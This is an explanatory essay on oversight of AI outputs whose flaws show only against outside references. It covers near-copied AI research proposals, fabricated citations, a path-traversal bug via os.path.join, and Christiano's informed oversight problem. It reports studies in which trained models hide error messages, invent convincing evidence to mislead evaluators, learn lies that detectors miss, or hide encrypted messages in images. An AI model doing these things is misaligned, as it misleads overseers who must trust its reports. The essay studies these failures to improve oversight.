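# Overseeing AI outputs whose flaws show only against reference knowledge the evaluator lacks

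## What makes a flaw invisible without a reference?

An evaluator is the person or AI system that judges an AI system's output. A careful evaluator can find some flaws just by reading the output, such as a sum that does not add up or a conclusion that contradicts the paragraph before it. Other flaws show only when the evaluator compares the output with a reference, which is outside material such as an earlier paper, a bibliographic record or a security rule. Such a flaw is reference-dependent, meaning that nobody can establish it from the output and the task alone.

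The research paper "DualDiff" has a flaw that readers can see only if they know an earlier paper. The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research and writes it up, produced DualDiff, and the system's developers showcased it. The paper describes a way to combine two diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, report that this method matches the one in a published paper on a "Switch Diffusion Transformer". The gating mechanism is identical, and DualDiff's "diversity loss" closely follows the earlier paper's "diffusion prior loss". DualDiff does not credit the earlier paper, whose authors confirmed the match. Such an output is a near-copy, meaning that it takes its substance from an earlier work in different words and without credit.

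A fabricated citation can look just as ordinary. One paper at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language technology, cites an article by Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black called "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback". The entry gives a real journal, a volume and page numbers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found in *HalluCitation Matters* that the article does not exist. The title links to an unrelated paper about text encoders.

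Suppose a model writes a Python function that lets website visitors download files from one folder. The function refuses any file name with two dots in a row, the usual way to reach files outside a folder. It then joins the name to the folder's path with the standard command `os.path.join` and sends back the file. The tests pass because ordinary names work and names with two dots are refused. But according to Python's documentation, `os.path.join` discards the folder if the name after it starts with a slash, so a visitor who asks for `/etc/passwd` gets the server's list of user accounts.

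Rereading any of these outputs would not show whether it is flawed. An expert may spot the flaw at once, but only by comparing the output with what they remember of the earlier paper, the journal's contents or the odd behaviour of `os.path.join`. An evaluator who reads just as well but lacks that knowledge may be unable to see the same flaw.

Evaluators matter in training as well as in review. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well with those people or with a second model that predicts their preferences. An evaluator who supplies such scores is called a rater, and can be a person or an LLM judge, a large language model that applies a set of criteria to another model's output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that LLM judges are cheaper and faster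 than people, and that strong ones have agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. That agreement doesn't show that a judge catches these flaws, since the person it agrees with may have missed them too. Training can make the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

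Scalable oversight is the field of research on methods meant to let evaluators correctly judge the work of AI systems that know more, or can do more, than they do. Experts need these methods too, because, as *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out, AI-generated solutions are often hard to verify even for experts in the subject.

### Missing knowledge, missing time and missing skill

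An evaluator can miss a flaw because it lacks the reference, or because it lacks time, skill or reasoning ability. Experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, already separate some of these causes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) calls a set-up "information asymmetric" when the debaters have material that the judge lacks, and "capability asymmetric" when the judge is a weaker model.

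*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests both judges who lack knowledge and judges who lack ability. In some tasks, the debaters could read a source article and the judge could not. In others, everyone saw the same question, but the judge had less skill or reasoning ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also ran the article tasks with the judge able to read the article. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of missing knowledge, because only the judge's access to the article changes.

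Kenton and colleagues regard the hidden article as an artificial handicap. They would rather study a gap that also includes reasoning and creativity, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes the same view. That seems right for AI systems far beyond human ability. For near-copies and invented citations, though, a missing document is normal, and the problem is harder than in the experiment, where somebody has already picked out the right article and given it to the debaters. Someone reading DualDiff does not know which earlier paper to look for, or whether there is one.

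More time helps an evaluator only if they have a source to check against. A patient person with a good index and a free week could check every reference in a paper, but reviewers do not have that much time. Sakai and colleagues counted a median of 39 references per paper across six language-technology conferences. If each took two minutes to check (a guess, for illustration), a reviewer would need 78 minutes before assessing any of the research. They add that reviewers often handle many papers on unfamiliar topics, and that perhaps only people with expertise close to the cited work would notice an invented reference.

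An evaluator who has the right reference can still reach the wrong verdict, because using the reference takes skill. When Gupta and Pruthi gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both a copied research proposal and its source, it still missed 11% of the copies. An LLM judge may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges marking answers to questions often failed to follow the reference answer when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The experimenters created this conflict by swapping the reference answers, so the result comes from a stress test, and it covers only question answering.

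### What would prove each flaw

One matching source is enough to prove a copy, so an evaluator who finds it doesn't need to check the rest of the literature. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise a paper called LongRecipe, about training language models to handle longer texts, as a new proposal called "Contextual Horizons". The proposal renames the components but keeps the figures: an extension from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), an 85% saving in computing resources, and one day of training on a single graphics processor. An evaluator who has both documents would find it hard to believe that these matches are a coincidence.

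Most cases are less blatant, and people can disagree about how much overlap makes a copy. Gupta and Pruthi asked the researchers who wrote the supposed source papers to check the experts' verdicts, and in four cases these researchers lowered the score by two or more points on a five-point scale. A failed search doesn't rule out a source, because the source may be in a collection that nobody searched.

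Showing that a citation is fabricated takes the opposite kind of evidence, the absence of any matching record. That absence is convincing only if the index is nearly complete, at least for the place where the work supposedly appeared, because otherwise the index could be missing a real work. Sakai and colleagues first matched titles against several databases, which left 2,950 papers with at least one suspicious citation. They then searched by hand and confirmed a fabricated citation in 295 of them. Reviewers for *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, also searched by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated only when repeated searches found no valid record and the entry contained verifiably false details.

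Absence is easy to prove when the list is short and closed. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) checked the Ukrainian statutes that AI models cited in answer to legal questions. One citation was to article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at article 193. Another was to article 261 of the Labour Code. That code runs to article 265, but no edition in the registry contained article 261. Ovcharov suspected that lawmakers had repealed it but could not rule out a gap in the registry, and left the case open.

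Real fragments can also reveal that a reference is invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes "chimeric" references, which combine plausible elements, some of them from real publications, into a publication that does not exist. One credits a paper on "ContrastiveMix" to Lin, Chen and Liu, but the real ContrastiveMix paper is by Do, Lee and Hwang and has a different subject. Finding the real paper makes it much more likely that the reference is fabricated, though the evaluator must still rule out a second paper with the same name. An unsupported citation, which cites a real work for a claim it does not contain, is simpler to confirm because reading the cited work is enough.

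A function is vulnerable if some input makes it break a security rule. For the download function, that input is `/etc/passwd`, and the rule is that visitors must never reach files outside the folder. Anyone given that input can run it and see the function fail. But an evaluator who doesn't know the rule, or how `os.path.join` treats a leading slash, has no reason to try it, and passing tests show only that the function is safe against the inputs someone thought to test.

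### The catch rate

To catch a near-copy by searching, an evaluator needs three things to go right. The source has to be in the collection; the chance of that is the coverage. The search has to return the source, given that the collection contains it, which is the retrieval recall. And the evaluator has to see the flaw with the right source in hand, which is recognition. Each chance assumes that the step before it succeeded, so they multiply:

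catch rate = coverage × retrieval recall × recognition

Suppose a collection holds 90% of the needed sources, a search returns 60% of those, and an evaluator recognises 89% of copies when given the source. The catch rate is 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.89 = 0.48, so about half of the copies get through. The 89% is GPT-4o's score in an experiment that supplied the source, and the other two figures are invented. A perfect evaluator would raise the catch rate only to 0.54. Improving the search to return 90% of the sources in the collection would instead raise it to 0.72.

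Gupta and Pruthi's results give a rough estimate of how often the search steps succeed. GPT-4o detected 89.0% of deliberate copies when it had the source, and 68.5% when it had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.77 for coverage and retrieval recall combined. Most of the loss probably comes from retrieval, since the researchers had chosen the sources from papers that Semantic Scholar had returned earlier, which should put coverage close to 1. This estimate assumes that GPT-4o recognised copies equally well in both set-ups. The copies were also of single papers, which Gupta and Pruthi consider easier to detect than the output of a system built to produce new ideas.

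The same product applies to vulnerabilities if the collection is a set of security rules. The set has to include the relevant rule, and the evaluator has to think of that rule while reading the code and then see that the code breaks it.

### What a gap in the collection does

If the source of a near-copy is missing from the collection, the search finds nothing and the copy passes as original. Likewise, a security flaw goes undetected if the rule it breaks is missing. Citation checks have the opposite problem, because a genuine work that is missing from the index looks invented.

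Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 citations are fabricated, that the index holds 90% of the genuine works, and that the search makes no mistakes. The check flags all 10 fabrications, but it also flags 99 of the 990 genuine citations because the index lacks them. Its false alarm rate, the share of sound items that it wrongly flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are truly flawed, is about 9%. So when fabrication is rare, most of the flagged citations can be genuine even if the index seems fairly complete.

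Ovcharov measured the effect by checking the same AI answers against an early and a later version of an index built from citations in Ukrainian court decisions. Four models had each answered the same 100 legal questions. Against the early version, which had about 467,000 citation records, 15–21% of the statutes the models cited appeared to be invented. Against the later version, which had 331 million, 0.1–1.1% did. Ovcharov also checked 54 citations that the early index had flagged in a separate, search-assisted system's answers, and all 54 were real. They included six consecutive Customs Code articles on customs violations, cited in an answer on that subject.

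Rarely cited sources are more likely to be missing. In Ovcharov's model of the early index, each citation record has the same chance *p* of being in the collection, so a statute with *k* records in the full collection appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At the early index's size, *p* is about 0.0014, so a statute that courts have cited 100 times has roughly a 13% chance of appearing, while one with 10,000 citations is almost certain to appear. Ovcharov acknowledges that real collections do not grow by uniform sampling. But if research indexes also cover obscure work less fully, then copying from an obscure paper is the least likely to be detected, and an honest citation of one is the most likely to be mistaken for a fabrication.

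A genuine citation can fail a check because the database lacks a record of it or because software extracted its text badly. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five citation checkers on a set that included 71 genuine references, and the tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of them, partly for both reasons. İlter had to withdraw an earlier estimate that 17% of the citations in a group of survey papers led nowhere, mostly because software had garbled the references while reading them from PDF files. The corrected audit separates "not found" from "not checked", so a failed lookup no longer counts as evidence against a reference. Automatic matching still left 326 references in doubt. On review, 13 were fabricated and most of the rest were real, including 19 that the indexes did not contain.

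## What does training reward when the evaluator cannot see the flaw?

When a rater misses a flaw during training, the score makes the model more likely to produce that kind of output again. This does more damage than a reviewer missing a flaw, which lets one bad output through. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this difficulty in March 2016 and called it the informed oversight problem.

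His set-up has two agents. Agent A gets a task *x* and produces an output *y*, which agent B, the overseer, scores. B's score is an estimate of the output's true value, U(*x*, *y*). Training adjusts A so that its outputs score higher, which works as long as B's estimates are sound. If B overrates some kind of output, training steers A towards it, whatever its true value.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* describes Christiano's example of plagiarism. A has to write an original analysis of a topic and can draw on a library. B scores the analysis but can read only a small fraction of the library. If A rewords an analysis from one of the books, B may well take it for original work and score it highly.

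*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, credits Christiano with the point that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Its example is a system that writes novels and is much less intelligent than its human overseer. The system plagiarises a novel and disguises the text with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search finds nothing, although a person with both books side by side would see the copying at once. The system needs to know only the book it copied, while the overseer doesn't know which book to look for and might have to read them all. Making an overseer a little smarter than the system it evaluates may therefore not help.

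### When copying pays

Suppose B gives honest work a score of 6, an undetected copy 9, and a detected copy 0. The undetected copy scores best because somebody else has already polished it. If B catches a share *c* of copies, a copy earns 9 × (1 − *c*) on average, which beats honest work whenever *c* is below one third. Copies average 8.1 at a catch rate of 10% and 4.5 at 50%.

A model in training produces many outputs, and some will copy heavily from something it has read. If those outputs score 8.1 on average and the others score 6, training makes copying more common, even if nobody designed the model to cheat.

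The catch rate needed to deter copying depends on how good the honest work is. If honest work scored 8, copying would score higher on average only if it were caught less than one ninth of the time. If honest work scored 3, that threshold would rise to two thirds. Oversight therefore has to be best on the tasks the model does worst, and the overseer may well find those tasks hard too.

An obvious remedy is to punish detected copies more heavily. Saunders proposes a penalty that grows as detection becomes less likely, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. With the scores above, a penalty *P* for a detected copy makes copying unprofitable if

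*P* > 3/*c* − 9

At a catch rate of 10%, any penalty above 21 is enough, but at 1% it has to exceed 291. At zero no penalty helps, because B never imposes it. Taylor and colleagues give an example of a flaw with a catch rate of zero. A system that draws cats replaces the random least significant bits of its pictures with encrypted messages. Without the key, B cannot tell these pictures from ordinary ones, even if B is more intelligent than the system.

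A larger penalty also does more harm when B flags original work by mistake. The penalty can deter copying only if B flags copies more often than original work. If B flags both equally often, the penalty lowers the expected reward for both by the same amount, and training still favors copying.

Saunders sees another problem, which arises even when A is trying to be original. A may not have read the whole library, so its analysis might resemble a book it has never seen. Heavy penalties would then push A away from Shakespeare, whom many others have written about, and towards an obscure blog post, even if an analysis of Shakespeare would be more useful. They would also favour work in which any faults would be hard to find.

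### A toy model of knowing more

Christiano also reduced the problem to a toy model in which A and B can make only a limited number of queries to an oracle, a black box that gives a fixed answer to every question. No answer can be worked out from the others, so the number of queries limits what each agent can know.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a short restatement of the problem, gives an example that fits this model. B wants A to output a random string of digits. The forbidden outputs are the oracle's answers to short questions, which correspond to the books in the library. A can cheat with a single query by picking a short question and submitting the oracle's answer as if it were random. The answer looks like any other random string, so B can expose the cheat only by trying questions one after another until it finds the one A asked.

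Suppose the short questions are strings of 40 binary digits, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. Even with a million queries, a million times as many as A used, B has only about a one in a million chance of finding the right question, so it misses almost every cheat. With the scores from the copying example, the penalty would have to be about 3.3 million.

Some hidden facts are easy to reveal because A can prove that its work is good. In another of Arbital's examples, A outputs part of a solved Sudoku. B cannot tell whether that part belongs to a valid solution, but A can settle this by showing the rest. According to a comment on the Arbital page, the forbidden strings are different, because the question that produces an output is a short proof that the output is bad, but no short proof can show that an output is good. Similarly, a single book can prove that a work was copied, but A has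 no comparable way to prove that its work is original.

### Why asking for sources may not help

Since A knows what it copied, B could ask for a list of sources and reward A for providing one. But Christiano argued that if the reward is small, A does better to leave out the incriminating sources, and if it is large, A does better to write derivative work so that it has sources to disclose.

In the copying example, if B still catches only 10% of hidden copies, no bonus for disclosure avoids these failures. Suppose B adds a bonus when A names a source it has copied. A hidden copy averages 8.1, while a disclosed copy gets 0 for the work plus the bonus. Hiding the copy scores highest if the bonus is below 8.1, and copying openly scores highest if it is above. Original work scores 6, so it is never the best option. It would be only if B caught more than a third of hidden copies, and then B wouldn't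 need the bonus to deter copying.

Taylor and colleagues discuss a more general form of the idea, which they also attribute to Christiano. A would produce a report alongside each output to help B judge it, and B would score the report on how informative it was, even when the report lowered the output's score. They doubt that anyone can say in advance what such a report should contain. A list of books would reveal plagiarism, but not messages hidden in pictures or an offence that nobody has thought of. The comment on the Arbital page repeats Christiano's worry that if one agent chooses both the output and the information about it, rewarding the information will change the output.

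B could avoid relying on A's cooperation by examining how A produced the output, for instance by checking a log of what A had read. Arbital mentions a bolder version in which B sees A's thought processes, but B would then have to understand how A's mind works.

### Does it matter outside art and literature?

When a reader of his later posts objected that original art is a low-stakes example, Christiano pointed to an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. Its owner gives it a high reward when there seems to have been no attack, so training favours anything that leads the owner to conclude that nothing happened, whether that is stopping the attackers or disabling the alarms. Even an owner who watches everything the agent sees may miss an attack, because a stream of bits can look harmless to someone who doesn't understand it as well as the agent does.

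The reader then asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action it doesn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer who rejects them all gives up much of what makes the agent useful. Less strict developers would then have more capable systems. He also said that any real action has many consequences the overseer doesn't understand, so there is no clear line between actions it understands and those it doesn't.

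The second answer seems stronger for the flaws discussed here. A rater can refuse to reward code that is too tangled to follow, but the download function that leaks `/etc/passwd` is short and readable. A rater who does not know the odd behaviour of `os.path.join` would feel sure they understood the function.

### What RLHF learns from a rater who sees only part

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed mathematically what happens when RLHF relies on raters who see only part of what the AI system did. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers whichever behaviour has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited data it learns the behaviour that looks best to the rater.

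How good a behaviour looks can differ from how good it is in either direction, so on average

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose training settles on a behaviour that looks better than the truly best one but is in fact worse. By the equation, the rater must either overestimate it more than the best behaviour, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which they call overjustification if true value also falls. Both can happen together. They prove that at least one must occur whenever standard RLHF and the true goal favour different behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preferences without a separate reward model.

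One example of deceptive inflation is an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log contains no message about the installation, the agent may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the errors. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to one showing an error, so training teaches the agent to hide errors. In simulations, the agent switched between hiding errors and installing openly at exactly the level of rater suspicion the theory predicted.

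Too much suspicion also causes problems. In their other example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a detailed log, which the rater dislikes reading. If the rater tends to suspect that the agent skipped the job, training favours producing the detailed log, which is a case of overjustification. Training favours skipping the job if the rater is too trusting.

In this model, a rater who doesn't know the source of a near-copy can't tell it from an equally polished original, so the rater must give both the same score. More suspicion would lower both scores by the same amount.

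Lang and colleagues also asked whether developers could correct for the rater's blind spots if they knew exactly what the rater believed. They simulated four cases in which standard RLHF went wrong. The correction led to the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of those to luck. In the fourth, the agent went on hiding errors because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent used the hiding command. The rater's choices therefore reveal only an average of how much the rater values the two kinds of success, and even unlimited feedback would not separate them. Similarly, if a rater can never tell copies from originals, feedback presumably can't reveal how much the rater values originality. One remedy they mention is to mix cheap ratings with some expensive ones from raters who see everything.

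### An experiment with human evaluators, and a dispute about it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on people. The researchers trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, small even for the time. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems. The researchers could check correctness independently, using answers agreed on by people without a time limit for the questions and an average of 34 tests per program for the code.

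The training rewards were automated stand-ins for human judgement. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models: one that imitated people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly ran a few simple tests of their own.

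Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python then judged outputs from before and after training, without being told which were which. Each task had 250 questions. The readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program. They approved more of the outputs from after training, but those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

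| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

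The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the change. The wrong outputs had become harder to fault. The question-answering model made up evidence both before and after training, but some of the earlier evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant. The later evidence was more convincing, and one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of invented statistics. Wrong programs tended to be harder to read after training, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the version from before training passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

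In the question task, the evaluators lacked time more than references. They had three minutes, but the average passage was about 5,000 tokens long and would take perhaps fifteen minutes to read. Lacking time is a milder handicap than not knowing that a source exists.

The result soon became a standard reference for the idea that RLHF teaches models to mislead, though the experiment behind it is now disputed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in reward can cause sudden changes in behaviour, presents the result as an example of such a change, with apparent performance up 9.4 points and true performance down 1.8.

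*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports from the code that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage during training. They could therefore reward only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained saw just the opening of each passage, which GPT-4o estimated was too short to settle the answer in 86–88% of cases. Since that model usually could not work out the right answer, it could raise its reward only by being more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

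They then repaired the set-up for the general reward model by giving both models the full passages, switching to a newer model that could handle the length, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of accuracy falling as the reward rose did not return. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, where they found less severe truncation. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

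Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, because real raters often lack the time to check a long document and they wanted the reward model to have the same weakness. They also said that many developers shorten long inputs because they lack computing power. Chandna and colleagues printed this reply with an earlier version of the critique.

The critics seem right that we can learn little from these numbers about a developer who gives the reward model the documents it needs. But a reward model without the passage is a reasonable stand-in for a rater without the reference, and on that point the two teams' results agree fairly well. Training made the answers more accurate only when the reward model had the passage. The experiment is a poorer test of Christiano's problem, in which A knows something that B does not, because the model in training usually lacked the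 answer too.

### When the model learns what the overseer misses

The copying example assumes that the catch rate stays the same throughout training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, give a reason to doubt this. They trained chat models to answer questions about facts in their instructions, such as a company's recent mistakes. Simulated raters preferred a lie to the truth unless a lie detector caught it. The detector looked for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. The reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If the catch rate were fixed, lying would earn less on average than telling the truth once the detector caught more than a third of the lies.

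In practice the detector had to be much better than that. Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, in which the model tries several answers to each question and learns from the ones that score best. These models lied most of the time unless the detector caught more than about 70% of lies in the original data, because they learned to tell lies that it missed. Models trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, had less chance to discover such lies and lied much less. Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also reduced lying.

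A model trained against a search for sources might likewise learn to copy from sources the search does not cover. GPT-4o found 68.5% of copies through Semantic Scholar, well above the one third needed in the copying example, but Gupta and Pruthi measured this on copies produced without training against the search. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies and keeping a separate check out of training to test whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training.

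## Why do experts rate near-copied work as original?

In the 2024 study *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had language technology researchers judge research proposals, some written by people and 81 by an AI system. More than 100 researchers took part in the study. Reviewers read the proposals in mixed order and scored them on criteria such as novelty, excitement and feasibility. They rated the AI system's proposals as more novel than the human ones.

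Si and colleagues published four of the AI-written proposals as examples. Gupta and Pruthi gave the same four to experts with a different instruction, to presume plagiarism and look for the source. One proposal matched a single published paper part for part, and much of another's method came from two or three papers. The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed both findings.

### What experts find when they look for a source

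Gupta and Pruthi recruited 13 experts, mostly doctoral students and recent graduates, to judge 50 AI-written documents. Of these, 36 were proposals on 12 topics that the experts said they knew well. The researchers generated five proposals per topic by running Si and colleagues' released code with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the experts chose three per topic to judge. Developers had already showcased the other 14 documents, which were the four from Si and colleagues and ten papers by the AI Scientist, the system that produced DualDiff.

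The experts scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. Whenever an expert gave a 4 or 5, the researchers emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score if they disagreed.

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Confirmed by source authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Method matches one or two earlier papers part for part | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | Much of the method comes from two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
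| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | – |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | – |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 | – |

Gupta and Pruthi count a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism. Source authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Adding the cases where nobody could reach the source authors brings the total to 18 (36%).

The confirmed copies include 5 of the 14 showcased documents and 7 of the 36 fresh proposals. These samples are too small to show that showcased work is copied more often. But developers presumably choose their examples with some care, and they still included copies.

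The instruction to find a source probably matters because it makes the expert search for earlier work. A reviewer who scores novelty can compare a proposal with whatever earlier work comes to mind, and if nothing does, the proposal looks new. Nobody can check that comparison afterwards, but once an expert names a source, anyone can read the two documents side by side.

The suspicious experts also received extra help in the form of two worked examples of copied proposals and a tip to paste a summary of the method into OpenScholar, a search tool for research papers. So the difference between the two studies' results could come from suspicion, a better search, or both.

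### The "Semantic Resonance" proposal

One of the showcased proposals from Si and colleagues, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", is about how to tell when a language model is unsure of its answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun had published a method for this in *Generating with Confidence* (2023) that needs only the model's text, not its internal probabilities.

The method is to ask the model the same question several times, measure how similar each pair of answers is in meaning, and put the results in a grid of numbers called a weighted adjacency matrix. The model is probably confident if most of the answers agree, and probably guessing if they differ widely.

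The proposal takes the same approach but calls the grid a "resonance graph". In mathematics, a graph is a set of points joined by lines, and a weighted adjacency matrix is a standard way to write one down. Suppose a model gives three answers. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. The matrix lists these numbers in rows and columns, and the graph shows the same information as three points with one strong link and two weak ones.

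Gupta and Pruthi trace every part of the proposed method to a section of the earlier paper, *Generating with Confidence*, whose authors agreed that the proposal copies their work. The proposal rewords the descriptions and reorganises the presentation, and the reviewers in the original study did not notice the copying.

Both titles contain the phrase "uncertainty quantification", so a search on the topic would probably have listed the earlier paper among many others. A reviewer would still have had to open it, read the method and work out that a resonance graph is an adjacency matrix. That takes time, and someone scoring a proposal for novelty has little reason to spend it.

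Gupta and Pruthi suggest that the model may have learned to disguise existing work. But the system around the model could produce the same result even if the model had no such tendency. The system makes proposals compete in pairs, where a published method described in new words should do well. It then discards any proposal it can link to an earlier paper, so any copies that remain are ones it failed to detect.

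### How far to trust the 24%

The study's instructions encouraged the experts to find copies. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts the study's hypothesis, advised them to assume that a proposal was probably a rephrased version of existing research, and asked them to concentrate on cases that deserved a 4 or a 5. The researchers acknowledge that this may have biased the scores upwards.

The source authors corrected some of that bias. They gave verdicts on 18 documents and lowered the scores of six to a 2 or a 3, so a third of the accusations they checked did not hold up. If they had upheld the same share of the unconfirmed cases, the total would be about 16 of the 50 documents (32%). Source authors are not neutral either, since researchers can be quick to see their own ideas in other people's work.

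Other errors lower the figure, because the experts had limited time and gave a copy a low score when they failed to find its source. Gupta and Pruthi therefore regard their result as a likely lower bound. That seems too confident, since the instructions raise the figure. The sample is also small enough that, from chance alone, the true rate for such documents could be anywhere between about 14% and 37%.

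A bigger weakness is that the experts judged no human-written proposals, so nobody knows how many copies the same suspicious experts would have found in doctoral students' work. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, offer a rough idea of how often people submit unoriginal work. They collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023, and converted the reviewers' novelty scores to a five-point scale. About 5% of the ideas got the lowest score, which means every aspect of the work already exists. Another 22% got the next lowest, which means the work is a minor variation on existing work. But these papers normally cite the work they build on, so a low score doesn't mean a paper was copied. The collection also leaves out papers whose reviewers disagreed a lot about novelty.

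Credit matters most for documents that scored 4. Much good research openly combines methods from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi gave their experts a definition of plagiarism that depends on whether the source is acknowledged, and none of the documents they counted as plagiarized acknowledged its source. When the researchers asked models to add citations, the models mostly cited a few well-known papers.

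Human reviewers tolerate a good deal of overlap. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 160 ICLR submissions where a reviewer objected that an earlier paper already made one of the contributions. ICLR accepted 62 of them. A reader who considers combined borrowing normal might count only the documents with a confirmed score of 5, which make up 14% of the sample.

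The study is therefore much better evidence that experts miss convincing near-copies than of how common such copies are. Its documents also come from 2024 systems, and newer systems may copy more or less often.

### Why the automatic check let the copies through

The system that Si and colleagues built does check its own proposals for copying. The check works in three steps:

1. A language model writes a query about the proposal and sends it to Semantic Scholar. It uses the results to write the next query, and stops after collecting 100 papers or running ten rounds.
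2. A language model scores the papers for relevance and keeps the ten most similar.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the proposal with each of the ten in turn. If it judges any of them substantially similar, the system discards the proposal.

The check discards only about 1% of proposals. Experts and source authors identified seven copies (19%) among the 36 fresh proposals that had passed it. If these rates held generally, the check would remove one proposal in every 100 and let through about 19 copies, so it would catch at most about 5% of the copies. This is a very rough estimate from 36 proposals, and an expert's 4 may be a looser standard than "substantially similar". More searching may not help much. The AI Scientist ran 20 rounds of searches for work related to DualDiff and still missed the paper that DualDiff matches.

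Gupta and Pruthi also tested the check on deliberate copies. They gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 40 papers on each of the 12 topics and told it to disguise each paper as a new proposal. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to do this.) Both models then tried to detect the resulting 480 copies in three ways.

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The copy and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
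| The copy and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The copy alone, relying on memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The researchers think GPT-4o did better from memory because it had written the copies itself. They capped the search at 50 papers and five rounds, which may have slightly lowered the scores in the middle row.

Two other tools, Turnitin and OpenScholar, each missed all 36 copies that the researchers gave them. Their true detection rates are clearly low but may not be exactly zero, since a tool that catches 8% of copies would miss all 36 about one time in 20. Turnitin's failure is unsurprising, because this commercial service looks for matching text and the copies share little wording with their sources. OpenScholar was more promising, because it can search an index of 45 million open-access papers by meaning. On the 12 confirmed copies from the expert study, OpenScholar listed the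 source for one and Turnitin for none.

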